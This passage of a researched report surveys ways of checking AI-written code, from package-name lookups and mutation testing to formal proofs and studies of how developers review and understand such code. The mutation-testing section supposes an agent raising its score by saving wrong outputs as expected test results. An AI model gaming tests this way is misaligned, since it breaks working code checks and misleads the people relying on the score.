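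The tool raised no false alarms. It found 73% of the cases with hallucinations in one model's code and 90% in the other's, and it doesn't need a complete project that compiles. But a lookup can't detect a real function used for the wrong job. Of the 68 faulty replacements, 21 contained no invented names.

A lookup can also happen while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects `pip install`, the command that downloads Python packages. The system then sets the probability of a token to zero if it would not continue any name on PyPI's list of 706,618 packages. The model can finish a name only when it matches a complete entry on the list.

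Five small open models invented between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages they recommended without PackMonitor and none with it. Using PackMonitor made their answers take 7% to 28% longer but did not change their scores on HumanEval.

The guarantee covers only names after `pip install` in a chat answer, not those in files that list a project's packages. Liu and colleagues did not test agents. Only someone who controls how the model picks its tokens can use the method. A model that starts to write an invented name will end up writing a real one instead, which may not be the package the code needs.

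Neither kind of lookup helps with the bill splitter, which imports nothing and calls a function that exists.

### Other static analysis

Other static analysis tools search for patterns that often cause trouble, such as a file the program never closes or text from a website visitor that goes straight into a database command. They can follow a value through many functions without running any of them. They would find nothing wrong with the bill splitter, because rounding the result of a division is normal.

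The main drawback is the time people spend on false alarms. Models can help filter these. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at a company, the best method told real warnings from false ones with 93% to 94% accuracy. But its recall stayed below the 90% the company expected, so people still had to review some warnings. Filtering also can't find problems that the original tool missed.

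### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures the tests instead of the code. A tool puts one small fault, called a mutation, into a copy of the program and runs the test suite. If every test still passes, the mutation has survived, and the tests would probably miss a similar mistake by a programmer or a model. The usual score is

mutation score = mutations that made a test fail / mutations that change the program's behavior

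The denominator is awkward because some mutations make no difference to what the program does, and often only a person can tell.

Suppose the tool replaces `round(total / n)` in the bill splitter with `total // n`, which drops the remainder. The test with 100 cents and four people still gets 25 cents each, so the mutation survives. This shows that the test doesn't check how the function handles leftover cents.

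A test with 100 cents and three people wouldn't distinguish the two versions either, since both give each person 33. But with 200 cents, the original gives each person 67 and the mutated version gives 66. A developer who works out the right answer by hand (67, 67 and 66) will see that both are wrong.

An agent told to raise the mutation score might save the original code's incorrect output (67, 67 and 67) as the expected result. The new test would catch the mutation and raise the score, but it would also reject any correct version of the function.

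Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time. Running a one-minute test suite on each of 1,000 mutations takes one machine about 17 hours, although tools can save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line.

### Property-based testing

An ordinary test checks one answer. For a property-based test, the programmer doesn't have to work out the correct answers, only state a rule that every answer must obey. A tool then generates hundreds of inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule.

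For the bill splitter, an obvious rule is that the shares add up to the total. With three people, two thirds of all totals break this rule, so the chance that none of ten random totals reveals the fault is (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. After finding a failure, these tools usually search for a simpler input that also fails. Here they might report a bill of 1 cent for two people, because the function rounds each share down to zero.

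The rule is not enough by itself, because this function also obeys it:

```python
def split(total, n):
    return [total] + [0] * (n - 1)
```

Suppose a function splits a bill among n people, and a test checks only that the shares add up to the total. A function that makes the first person pay everything would pass. A second rule, that no two shares differ by more than a cent, excludes this. A third rule must require exactly n shares, because otherwise a function that returned `[total]` for any number of people would pass.

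Together with the type checker's guarantee of whole cents, these rules settle almost everything. If no two shares differ by more than a cent, then k people pay m + 1 cents and the other n − k people pay m, where k is at least 0 and less than n. The shares add up to the total, so

total = n × m + k

This is the same division with a remainder as before, so m must be q and k must be r. The only open question is who pays the extra cents.

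Random inputs are much less likely to reveal a fault that affects a single value. If a tool tries 100 random order totals between $0 and $100, it has about a 1% chance of picking exactly $50 (5,000 cents), where the shop's free-shipping rule can go wrong. Many tools also try special values such as zero, but 5,000 cents gets no special treatment unless someone specifies it.

### Sanitizers and bounded model checking

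Some languages, including C and C++, let a program read or overwrite memory that it shouldn't, often without an error message. A sanitizer is a set of extra checks that the compiler builds into a program to report such errors while the program runs. It rarely gives false alarms, but it slows the program down and checks only the lines that run on the chosen inputs.

Bounded model checking translates the code into a large formula, without running the program, and searches for any input that would cause a violation. It follows each loop only a fixed number of times to keep the formula finite.

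Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared these methods on 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of the programs and people wrote the rest. The share of programs with a problem depended heavily on the check:

| Check | Models' programs | Human programs |
|---|---|---|
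| Tests: failed at least one | 81% | 25% |
| Static analysis with cppcheck: at least one warning | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| Static analysis with clang-tidy: at least one serious type of warning | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| Sanitizers: an error while running | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Bounded model checking: a violation, among programs it could decide | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The sanitizers found actual errors 3.6 times as often in the models' code as in the human code. After allowing for the task and for how many tests each program passed, the odds of such an error were still about twice as high. A team that relied on static analysis would conclude that the models' code was at least as safe as the human code, but most of cppcheck's warnings were about code quality, and longer programs got more of them.

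The comparison somewhat favors the human programs because contest judges had already accepted them, whereas each model's program was a single attempt with no advice about security. Adjusting for test results may not fully correct for this. The findings also don't carry over to today's leading models.

The sanitizers also found errors in 1.8% of the models' programs and 3.6% of the human programs that had passed every test. The human rate is higher here, reversing the earlier order, but few of the models' programs passed all their tests, so those that did were a select group.

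Bounded model checking reached a verdict on only 39.9% of the programs. It exceeded the one-minute time limit on 3,036 of them and couldn't read another 2,315. Many of the violations it reported were impossible in practice, because it treated every input as allowed. For example, it found that one program would fail if the number of items were −2,147,483,648. To avoid this, someone has to specify which inputs can occur.

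The two methods mostly flagged different programs. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657, the model checker flagged 1,280, and both flagged only 120. The checker gave no definite result for most of the programs that only the sanitizers flagged, but it reported success on 99 programs in which the sanitizers found an error. One of these programs kept a count that became too large after more than two billion repetitions of a loop, and the checker had followed the loop only ten times.

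A C++ version of the bill splitter would not trigger a sanitizer on ordinary bills, because losing a cent is neither a memory error nor an overflow. A model checker could find the fault only if someone added the rule that the shares must add up to the bill.

### Formal verification

A proof can cover every input with no limit on loops. The correct bill splitter gives q + 1 cents to r people and q cents to the other n − r, so the shares add up to

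r × (q + 1) + (n − r) × q = n × q + r = total

This holds for every whole-cent bill and any number of people. The same can't be proved for the faulty version, because its shares add up to n × round(total / n), which can differ from the total.

For larger programs, people write the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. This used to be extremely slow. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of code but took years of expert work to verify.

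Language models are suited to writing proofs because their mistakes can't get into the finished proof. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction*, "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker, itself a small, verified program, rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

In the largest example so far, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

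The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, which tries to crash open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each of its fuzz tests is a short program that passes an input to a library. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, explains that the project automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input would make the program fail. A ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a proof covers.

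EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 fuzz tests and inputs under 64 MB. They show that the compiled program exits normally in these cases, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers built into the code). The proofs do not cover parts of a library that those tests never reach. They also concern code compiled for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux.

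Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors instead, which are harder to model. A week later, the security company Zellic announced a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first such proof published.

Writing the proofs also exposed errors. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let a program write past the end of its memory.

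These no-crash proofs don't show that a library gives the right answers. The faulty bill splitter would pass the same check, since it returns 99 cents and exits normally. Proving that the answers are right requires a specification of what they should be. In one case, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

A checked proof can also be correct but prove too little to be useful. Someone could prove that the faulty bill splitter's shares add up to the total whenever the total divides evenly. The checker would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only "verified" might assume that it covered every bill.

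Models sometimes write formal statements that don't match the intended claim, without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In one study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's statements were formally acceptable, but only 60.5% expressed the intended claim.

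The proof may also not apply to the real program if a model first translates the program into a mathematical language and leaves something out. In a test that Tolmach and Klaus cite, such translations scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. Anthropic's and Zellic's projects avoid this problem by working directly on the compiled program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that verification still takes experts, but their examples support the point.

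### Can a second model review the first?

Someone who reads the bill splitter can notice that three times 33 isn't 100, even if nobody has written a rule about the sum. None of the checks above can do that. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

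For ordinary code review, the results so far are modest. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified to the pull requests that introduced them, then gave those pull requests to nine AI review systems. The best two, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs and nearly half of the most severe ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

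This test is harder than everyday review because developers had already merged all of these pull requests, so any human reviewers had missed the bugs too. But the researchers also made it easier by using a model to remove bugs that a reader couldn't have inferred from the code. The study didn't compare the automatic reviewers with people, and one of the two best used GPT-5.2, which is no longer among the leading models.

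The researchers counted 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but its bug detection rate was far lower, so someone who judged it by the quality of its comments would trust it too much. Having a model criticize and revise its own review improved both figures for every model tested.

Models also raise false alarms when they review code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they frequently judge correct code to have failed its requirements, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. An agent that acts on such a review may break working code. In Tileria and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini had to find invented names and explain what was wrong. It found 56% to 67% of the cases, and 50% to 67% of its flags were right. The lookup did better on both measures.

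False alarms also use up people's time. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its reward scheme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first:

P(both miss a fault) = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it, given that the first did)

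Suppose two reviewers each miss two thirds of the faults. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 44%. If they always miss the same faults, together they still miss 67%, and the second review finds nothing new. Models that learned from similar code may well be closer to the second case, since five models all invented some of the same package names.

Models can also agree on a false alarm. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the claim, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw that did not exist. If 80 agents each had an independent 50% chance of being wrong, they would all be wrong about once in 10²⁴ attempts. The agents' errors were clearly not independent, but one case can't show how often agents share an error.

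A single test settled the matter, so a review comment is much more useful if it comes with an input that demonstrates the fault. If the comment is only "The rounding looks wrong", another model may agree or disagree, but anyone can run the bill splitter with 100 cents and three people and check whether the shares add up to 100.

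## Do developers check AI-written code, and how well?

Most developers say they check AI-written code, and most do check it in some way when researchers watch them. But their checks often miss faults. In a 2026 controlled experiment, people using a coding agent fixed only 39% of the faults that automatic checks had let through, and they were usually confident about the code they got wrong.

### What developers say

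In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96% of 1,149 developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Of those surveyed, 38% said reviewing AI-written code took more effort than reviewing colleagues' code, and 27% said it took less.

The first two figures are less dramatic than they sound. The 96% includes everyone who did not "completely agree" that they trusted the code, even those who somewhat agreed. The 48% includes only those who "completely agree" that they always check, and some of the rest somewhat agreed. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* therefore incorrectly states in its headline that nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code". In the same survey, 95% said they spent at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output.

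*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of these, 82% said that developers still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. 47% said their organizations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14% had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently.

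Both surveys have commercial backers that benefit if readers conclude that their own checks are inadequate. Sonar sells code-checking tools, and CodeRabbit, which sponsored LeadDev's survey, sells AI code review. Sonar also reports that users of its tool were 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-written code, but companies that buy such a tool may be more careful in other ways.

Academic surveys also suggest that many developers take extra care with AI-written code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% of 203 developers said they compared an agent's output with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines and 38% relied on automated tests. Only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code roughly the same way as other pull requests. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about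 human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 61% said they needed more evidence before approving the AI-written ones. The share who would block a change if they were unsure about it was 19.4% for human-written code and 43.9% for AI-written code.

Scientists who program seem to check less formally. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 accounts of how they checked AI-written code. Just over half mentioned running the code, 19.4% mentioned reading it and 2.8% mentioned a test suite. Some scientists may have done checks they didn't mention.

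### What researchers see them do

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) describes developers working with an agent on 33 issues (reported bugs or requested features). They tested or debugged the code by hand for 21 of the issues. After 23% of their requests, they relied on watching the agent work and did not verify the changed lines or the agent's explanation.

Developers may also be less thorough with AI-written code than they intend. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated, choosing different passages for different participants. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it was labeled, up to 60% longer if the code was complex. But their eyes jumped about the same distance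 between points with or without the label, and those jumps are shorter when people read closely. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not count how many participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the interviews, some compared the model to a junior colleague whose work they had to check. But only two of the 14 caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the code for updating a profile took the user's ID from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained.

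One participant was satisfied with the result but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it in his real job. People may check less in a study because nothing depends on the code, so experiments like this one could make developers look more careless than they are at work.

### An experiment with hidden faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how many faults people found in AI-written code. They gave 36 people who knew Python six short tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

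In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had a result. This table shows how far they got:

| Stage | Tasks (out of 71) |
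|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without going through all these stages. The success rate along the main path is the product of the rates at each later stage:

26/71 = 40/71 × 35/40 × 30/35 × 26/30

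or roughly 37% = 56% × 88% × 86% × 87%. By far the biggest loss came at the first of these steps, choosing what to check. In 23 tasks people only made general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five others they produced a result that exposed the fault but didn't realize what it meant.

People were often confident in faulty solutions, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 (79%). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who found one hidden fault but missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher on the task where they found the fault.

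More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This doesn't prove that slower checking works better, since repairing a fault also takes time. But *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a survey of 116 developers in Bangladesh. Of these, 99.1% said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and those who read code carefully reported fewer such cases.

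After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden faults, up from 28%, mostly because they chose better checks and understood the results better, not because they checked more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak.

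The 39% is not a general detection rate for developers, because participants did not have to be professionals and success ranged from 8% for the hardest fault to 75% for the easiest. The experiment also didn't include human-written code for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have found more of the same faults in a colleague's code.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A developer who sees that all the tests passed and doesn't try a refund may be making this mistake. It can also lead people to follow wrong advice from the system, as when a developer sees a wrong total but believes the agent's explanation for it.

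One reason developers check too little is that checking code usually takes more effort than accepting it. In a randomized experiment, 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favorable attitude to AI.

A developer may miss a fault because it is hard to see rather than because of automation bias. Outside programming, researchers can separate the two by asking for a person's own answer first and then counting how often wrong advice changes a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this method in a study of pathologists. The method is hard to use with coding agents because a developer who asks for a program doesn't usually have their own version to compare it with.

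Tidy code gives a reviewer little reason to slow down, which makes the bias harder to resist. Every correct program also makes the next check seem less necessary. In interviews before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues heard from people who checked an AI system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed reliable. Stopping can be sensible for low-stakes work, but a long run of good results is little evidence of how the system will handle an unusual task.

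The volume of code also makes review harder. Half of LeadDev's respondents said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had become larger. If the number and average size both rise by 25%, reviewers have 56% more code to check and, working the same hours, 36% less time per line.

Better models may not make up for this. The number of faults that get past review is

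changes × share of changes with a fault × share of those faults that reviewers miss

More faults can get past review even when AI agents lower the fault rate, if reviewers check less carefully. As a made-up example, suppose a team reviews 100 changes a month, 10% have a fault, and reviewers miss 30% of the faulty ones. Three faults get through. If agents double the number of changes and halve the fault rate, there are still ten faults, but if reviewers now skim and miss 60% of them, six get through.

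In an experiment by Singh and colleagues (2026), described by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code changes. Labeling a change as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. This suggests that the size and complexity of AI agents' changes may matter more than whether reviewers know where the code came from.

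Using AI to review code doesn't necessarily reduce the human reviewer's work. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for reviews did not find it easier to keep up with pull requests. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew experts' attention to additional minor issues but did not help them find additional serious ones or save them time.

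The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they checked less when in a hurry. But *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that studies disagree on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. Rushed reviewers read less, but that could make them miss faults in human-written code too.

Weaker review doesn't always lead to a visible rise in repairs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. In the week after a pull request labeled as AI-written was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so these developers may have just been busier. The researchers could not tell whether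 a fix repaired the earlier change, and a week or two is too short for many faults to be found.

### Does an assistant make people's code less secure?

In an early experiment, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave security tasks to 47 students and professionals (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2023). Those with access to an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, wrote less secure code than the others and were more likely to overestimate its security.

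Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment exactly with a current model, and similar ones have given mixed results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of them. In one, 58 students using Codex introduced at most 10% more critical security bugs. In the other, with 25 students and professionals, GitHub Copilot improved security only on more complex problems.

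Mousavi and colleagues ran an experiment with 44 professional developers. Each did one Java task with Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. The tasks were to connect securely to a server and to let a program read a Gmail account with the user's permission. On the Gmail task, which was harder, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it.

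None of the code was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the researchers had told all participants that they would evaluate security. In the server task, for instance, nobody's code checked that the security certificate matched the server's name. Copilot made no significant difference to the types of mistake participants made. But every participant made certain mistakes, so the experiment could not have shown that Copilot made those more common.

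Most developers didn't realize that their code was insecure. Eight of the 44 said they had not solved the task securely after working without Copilot, and three said so after working with it. This difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' result, but it was not statistically significant. The evidence that assistants make people's code less secure therefore comes mainly from one experiment with an old model. The evidence that developers overestimate the security of their code is stronger, but they do this without AI too.

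### Misjudging the time saved

Developers can also be wrong about how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, which METR (2026) has since followed up, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

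The trial measured speed, not how well people check code, but it is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which developers describe their own work. If developers can't tell whether a tool saved them time, they may also not know how carefully they reviewed its output.

The slowdown result is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so a small slowdown is still possible for both groups.

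METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

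METR believes these problems mostly made the benefit of AI look smaller than it was, and that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, though METR can't say by how much. Some developers report very large gains, but METR warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable, as it found in its first trial.

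## How well do people understand code they had a model write?

In a November 2026 experiment, people understood a program they had written with a model a little less well than one they had written alone, but much better than one they had never seen. Results from other studies range from a large loss of understanding to no clear difference, partly because the studies test different kinds of knowledge.

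### Finding faults in one's own program

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each person wrote one short program alone and another with a chat model, and both programs had to pass the researchers' tests before the person could move on. For a third program, they only read the description. The tasks were to remove the final line break from a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. The researchers varied which task each person did alone, which they did with the model, and which they only read about.

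The researchers had presented the study as one about code quality and efficiency so that participants wouldn't study the code unusually closely. They then put mutations (deliberate faults, such as adding one to a number or reversing a condition) into the code, four in each of a participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants searched all three programs for the faults, since someone who understands a program well should notice a wrong line sooner.

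| | Written alone | Written with the model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, adjusted for task, order and experience | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marked lines that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The difference between the first two columns is modest. In the adjusted figures, each fault took 22% less time to find in the program written alone, with a confidence interval from 1% to 38%. People also missed 20% of the faults in the program written with the model, compared with 11.5% in the other. The advantage over unseen code is much clearer. (The paper's statement that people took "268% longer" on self-written than on unseen code has the two the wrong way round, and the difference is 168%.)

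People took 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a program alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the model. The model saved them about ten minutes, and the later search took only 30 seconds longer. A developer would have to do about 20 such searches to use up the time saved. But this estimate leaves out the extra faults that people missed, any one of which could take up far more than ten minutes.

Participants don't seem to have spent the saved time on checking. In the screen recordings, 26 people ran their program when writing alone and 25 did when writing with the model. The test suite was similar, with 25 people running it when working alone and 27 when working with the model. Ten people said in interviews that they had checked the model's code only superficially. One of them said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

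Many participants had a fair idea of how well they knew their programs. Of the 33 who rated their understanding before searching for faults, 18 gave both programs the same rating, 12 gave a higher rating to the one they had written alone, and three gave it a lower rating. People who gave a program a higher rating tended to find its faults faster. People may be better at judging how well they know a program than whether it is right, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were usually confident in faulty solutions.

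### How much of the difference is memory?

Participants said they had noticed 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the code written with the model. Multiplying these figures by the share of faults found suggests that people spotted about 52% of all the faults in their own code from memory, and about 27% in the program written with the model. They found about 76% and 72% of the remaining faults, respectively, so apart from memory they were almost equally good at finding faults in the two programs. This calculation is crude, because people can't always tell memory from reasoning and might have worked out some of the remembered faults anyway.

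Participants searched for the faults in the same session in which they wrote the programs, when memory helps most. After six months, a developer will have forgotten many of a program's lines, whoever wrote them. They may still remember why the program works the way it does, but the experiment didn't test that separately.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked more varied questions. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Half used a coding agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the program themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the pieces that a question was about:

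| Question | Correct with the agent | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if it changed in this way? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent users barely recognized their own code. But both pieces do the same job, so a person could understand the program well without knowing which version it contains. The third question is stronger evidence because the agent users had the code in front of them and were still less likely to know its purpose.

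The groups did equally well on the fourth question, which is closest to what a developer has to work out before changing a program. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the question may have been too easy, or that working with an agent teaches people how a website behaves but not how its code works. The agent users also had more to remember, because their JavaScript files were about 50% longer.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users started with better programs but ended up with similar scores. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the better starting code helped them about as much as their weaker comprehension hurt them. That is plausible, but the researchers could only observe how well students understood their programs, not control it, so other differences between the students may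 explain part of the apparent harm from weaker comprehension.

People may also lose track of the reasons behind their code. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, describes an experiment in which 69 people answered questions about code they had just written. The median score was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it. The drop was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why they had implemented something in a particular way. Someone who asks a model for the bill splitter, for example, may never notice the choice of who pays the extra cent, which they would have to make themselves if they wrote the code by hand.

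### Larger programs and stronger models

The programs in Oertel and colleagues' experiment each consisted of a single method, which a person can reread in a couple of minutes. Nobody can reread a project of several hundred files that quickly, so gaps in understanding could be much larger and take longer to close. Three participants who saw little or no difference in the experiment expected one with bigger tasks.

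The researchers also used a modest model, Qwen3-32B, which they ran on their own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off. Given only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt in all ten of their trials. Participants therefore often had to read its code to work out what was wrong. A current model would probably solve all three tasks on the first attempt, and people might then learn less about the resulting code. The researchers point out that people could also understand the code better, because a better model may write code that is closer to what the developer expects. They tested only a chat model, and an agent would have taken over even more of the work.

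The experiment therefore shows that people can lose some understanding of even a tiny program minutes after finishing it, though it can't show how much they lose in ordinary work.

Two studies used larger programs, and neither found a clear difference in understanding on average. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to a sports website with 3,818 lines of existing code. With GitHub Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in about half the time and passed 7.2 tests on average instead of 4.2. But they scored 7.27 out of 15 on questions about the existing code, compared with 7.86 without Copilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

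All the students worked without Copilot first. By the time they used it, they had already spent up to half an hour in the same code, which should have raised their second score. That gain could have hidden any loss of understanding from using Copilot. A study of 15 people would also miss anything but a large effect.

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 21 students added user registration to a web shop with nearly 250 files. Eleven could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and ten could only search the web. Afterwards they sketched how the parts of the system fit together and answered questions about the details. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.59 with AI and 0.62 without it. Six of the eleven students with AI finished the task, as did four of the ten without it. Everyone then had to add a login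 page with no outside help. Only three managed it, one of whom had used AI on the first task.

The questions in these two studies were mostly about code that the participants had not produced, either by hand or with a model, so the results don't contradict the finding that people know less about their own program after an agent has written it. They suggest that programming by hand for an hour or two in an unfamiliar project doesn't teach people much about the rest of it either. In Qiao and colleagues' study, people got only about half the points with or without Copilot.

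### Does it depend on how people use the model?

Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their participants into three groups by how much they seemed to rely on AI. The eight "AI-steered" developers, who let the model plan the work or seemed lost without it, scored 0.36 on comprehension. The ten who insisted on understanding a change but struggled to carry it out alone scored 0.76, and the three who could do everything themselves scored 0.73.

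This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used the comprehension results, including the sketches, to form the groups, so people who had understood little were more likely to be classed as AI-steered. Three of the eight also had no access to AI during the task, so using it can't explain their low scores.

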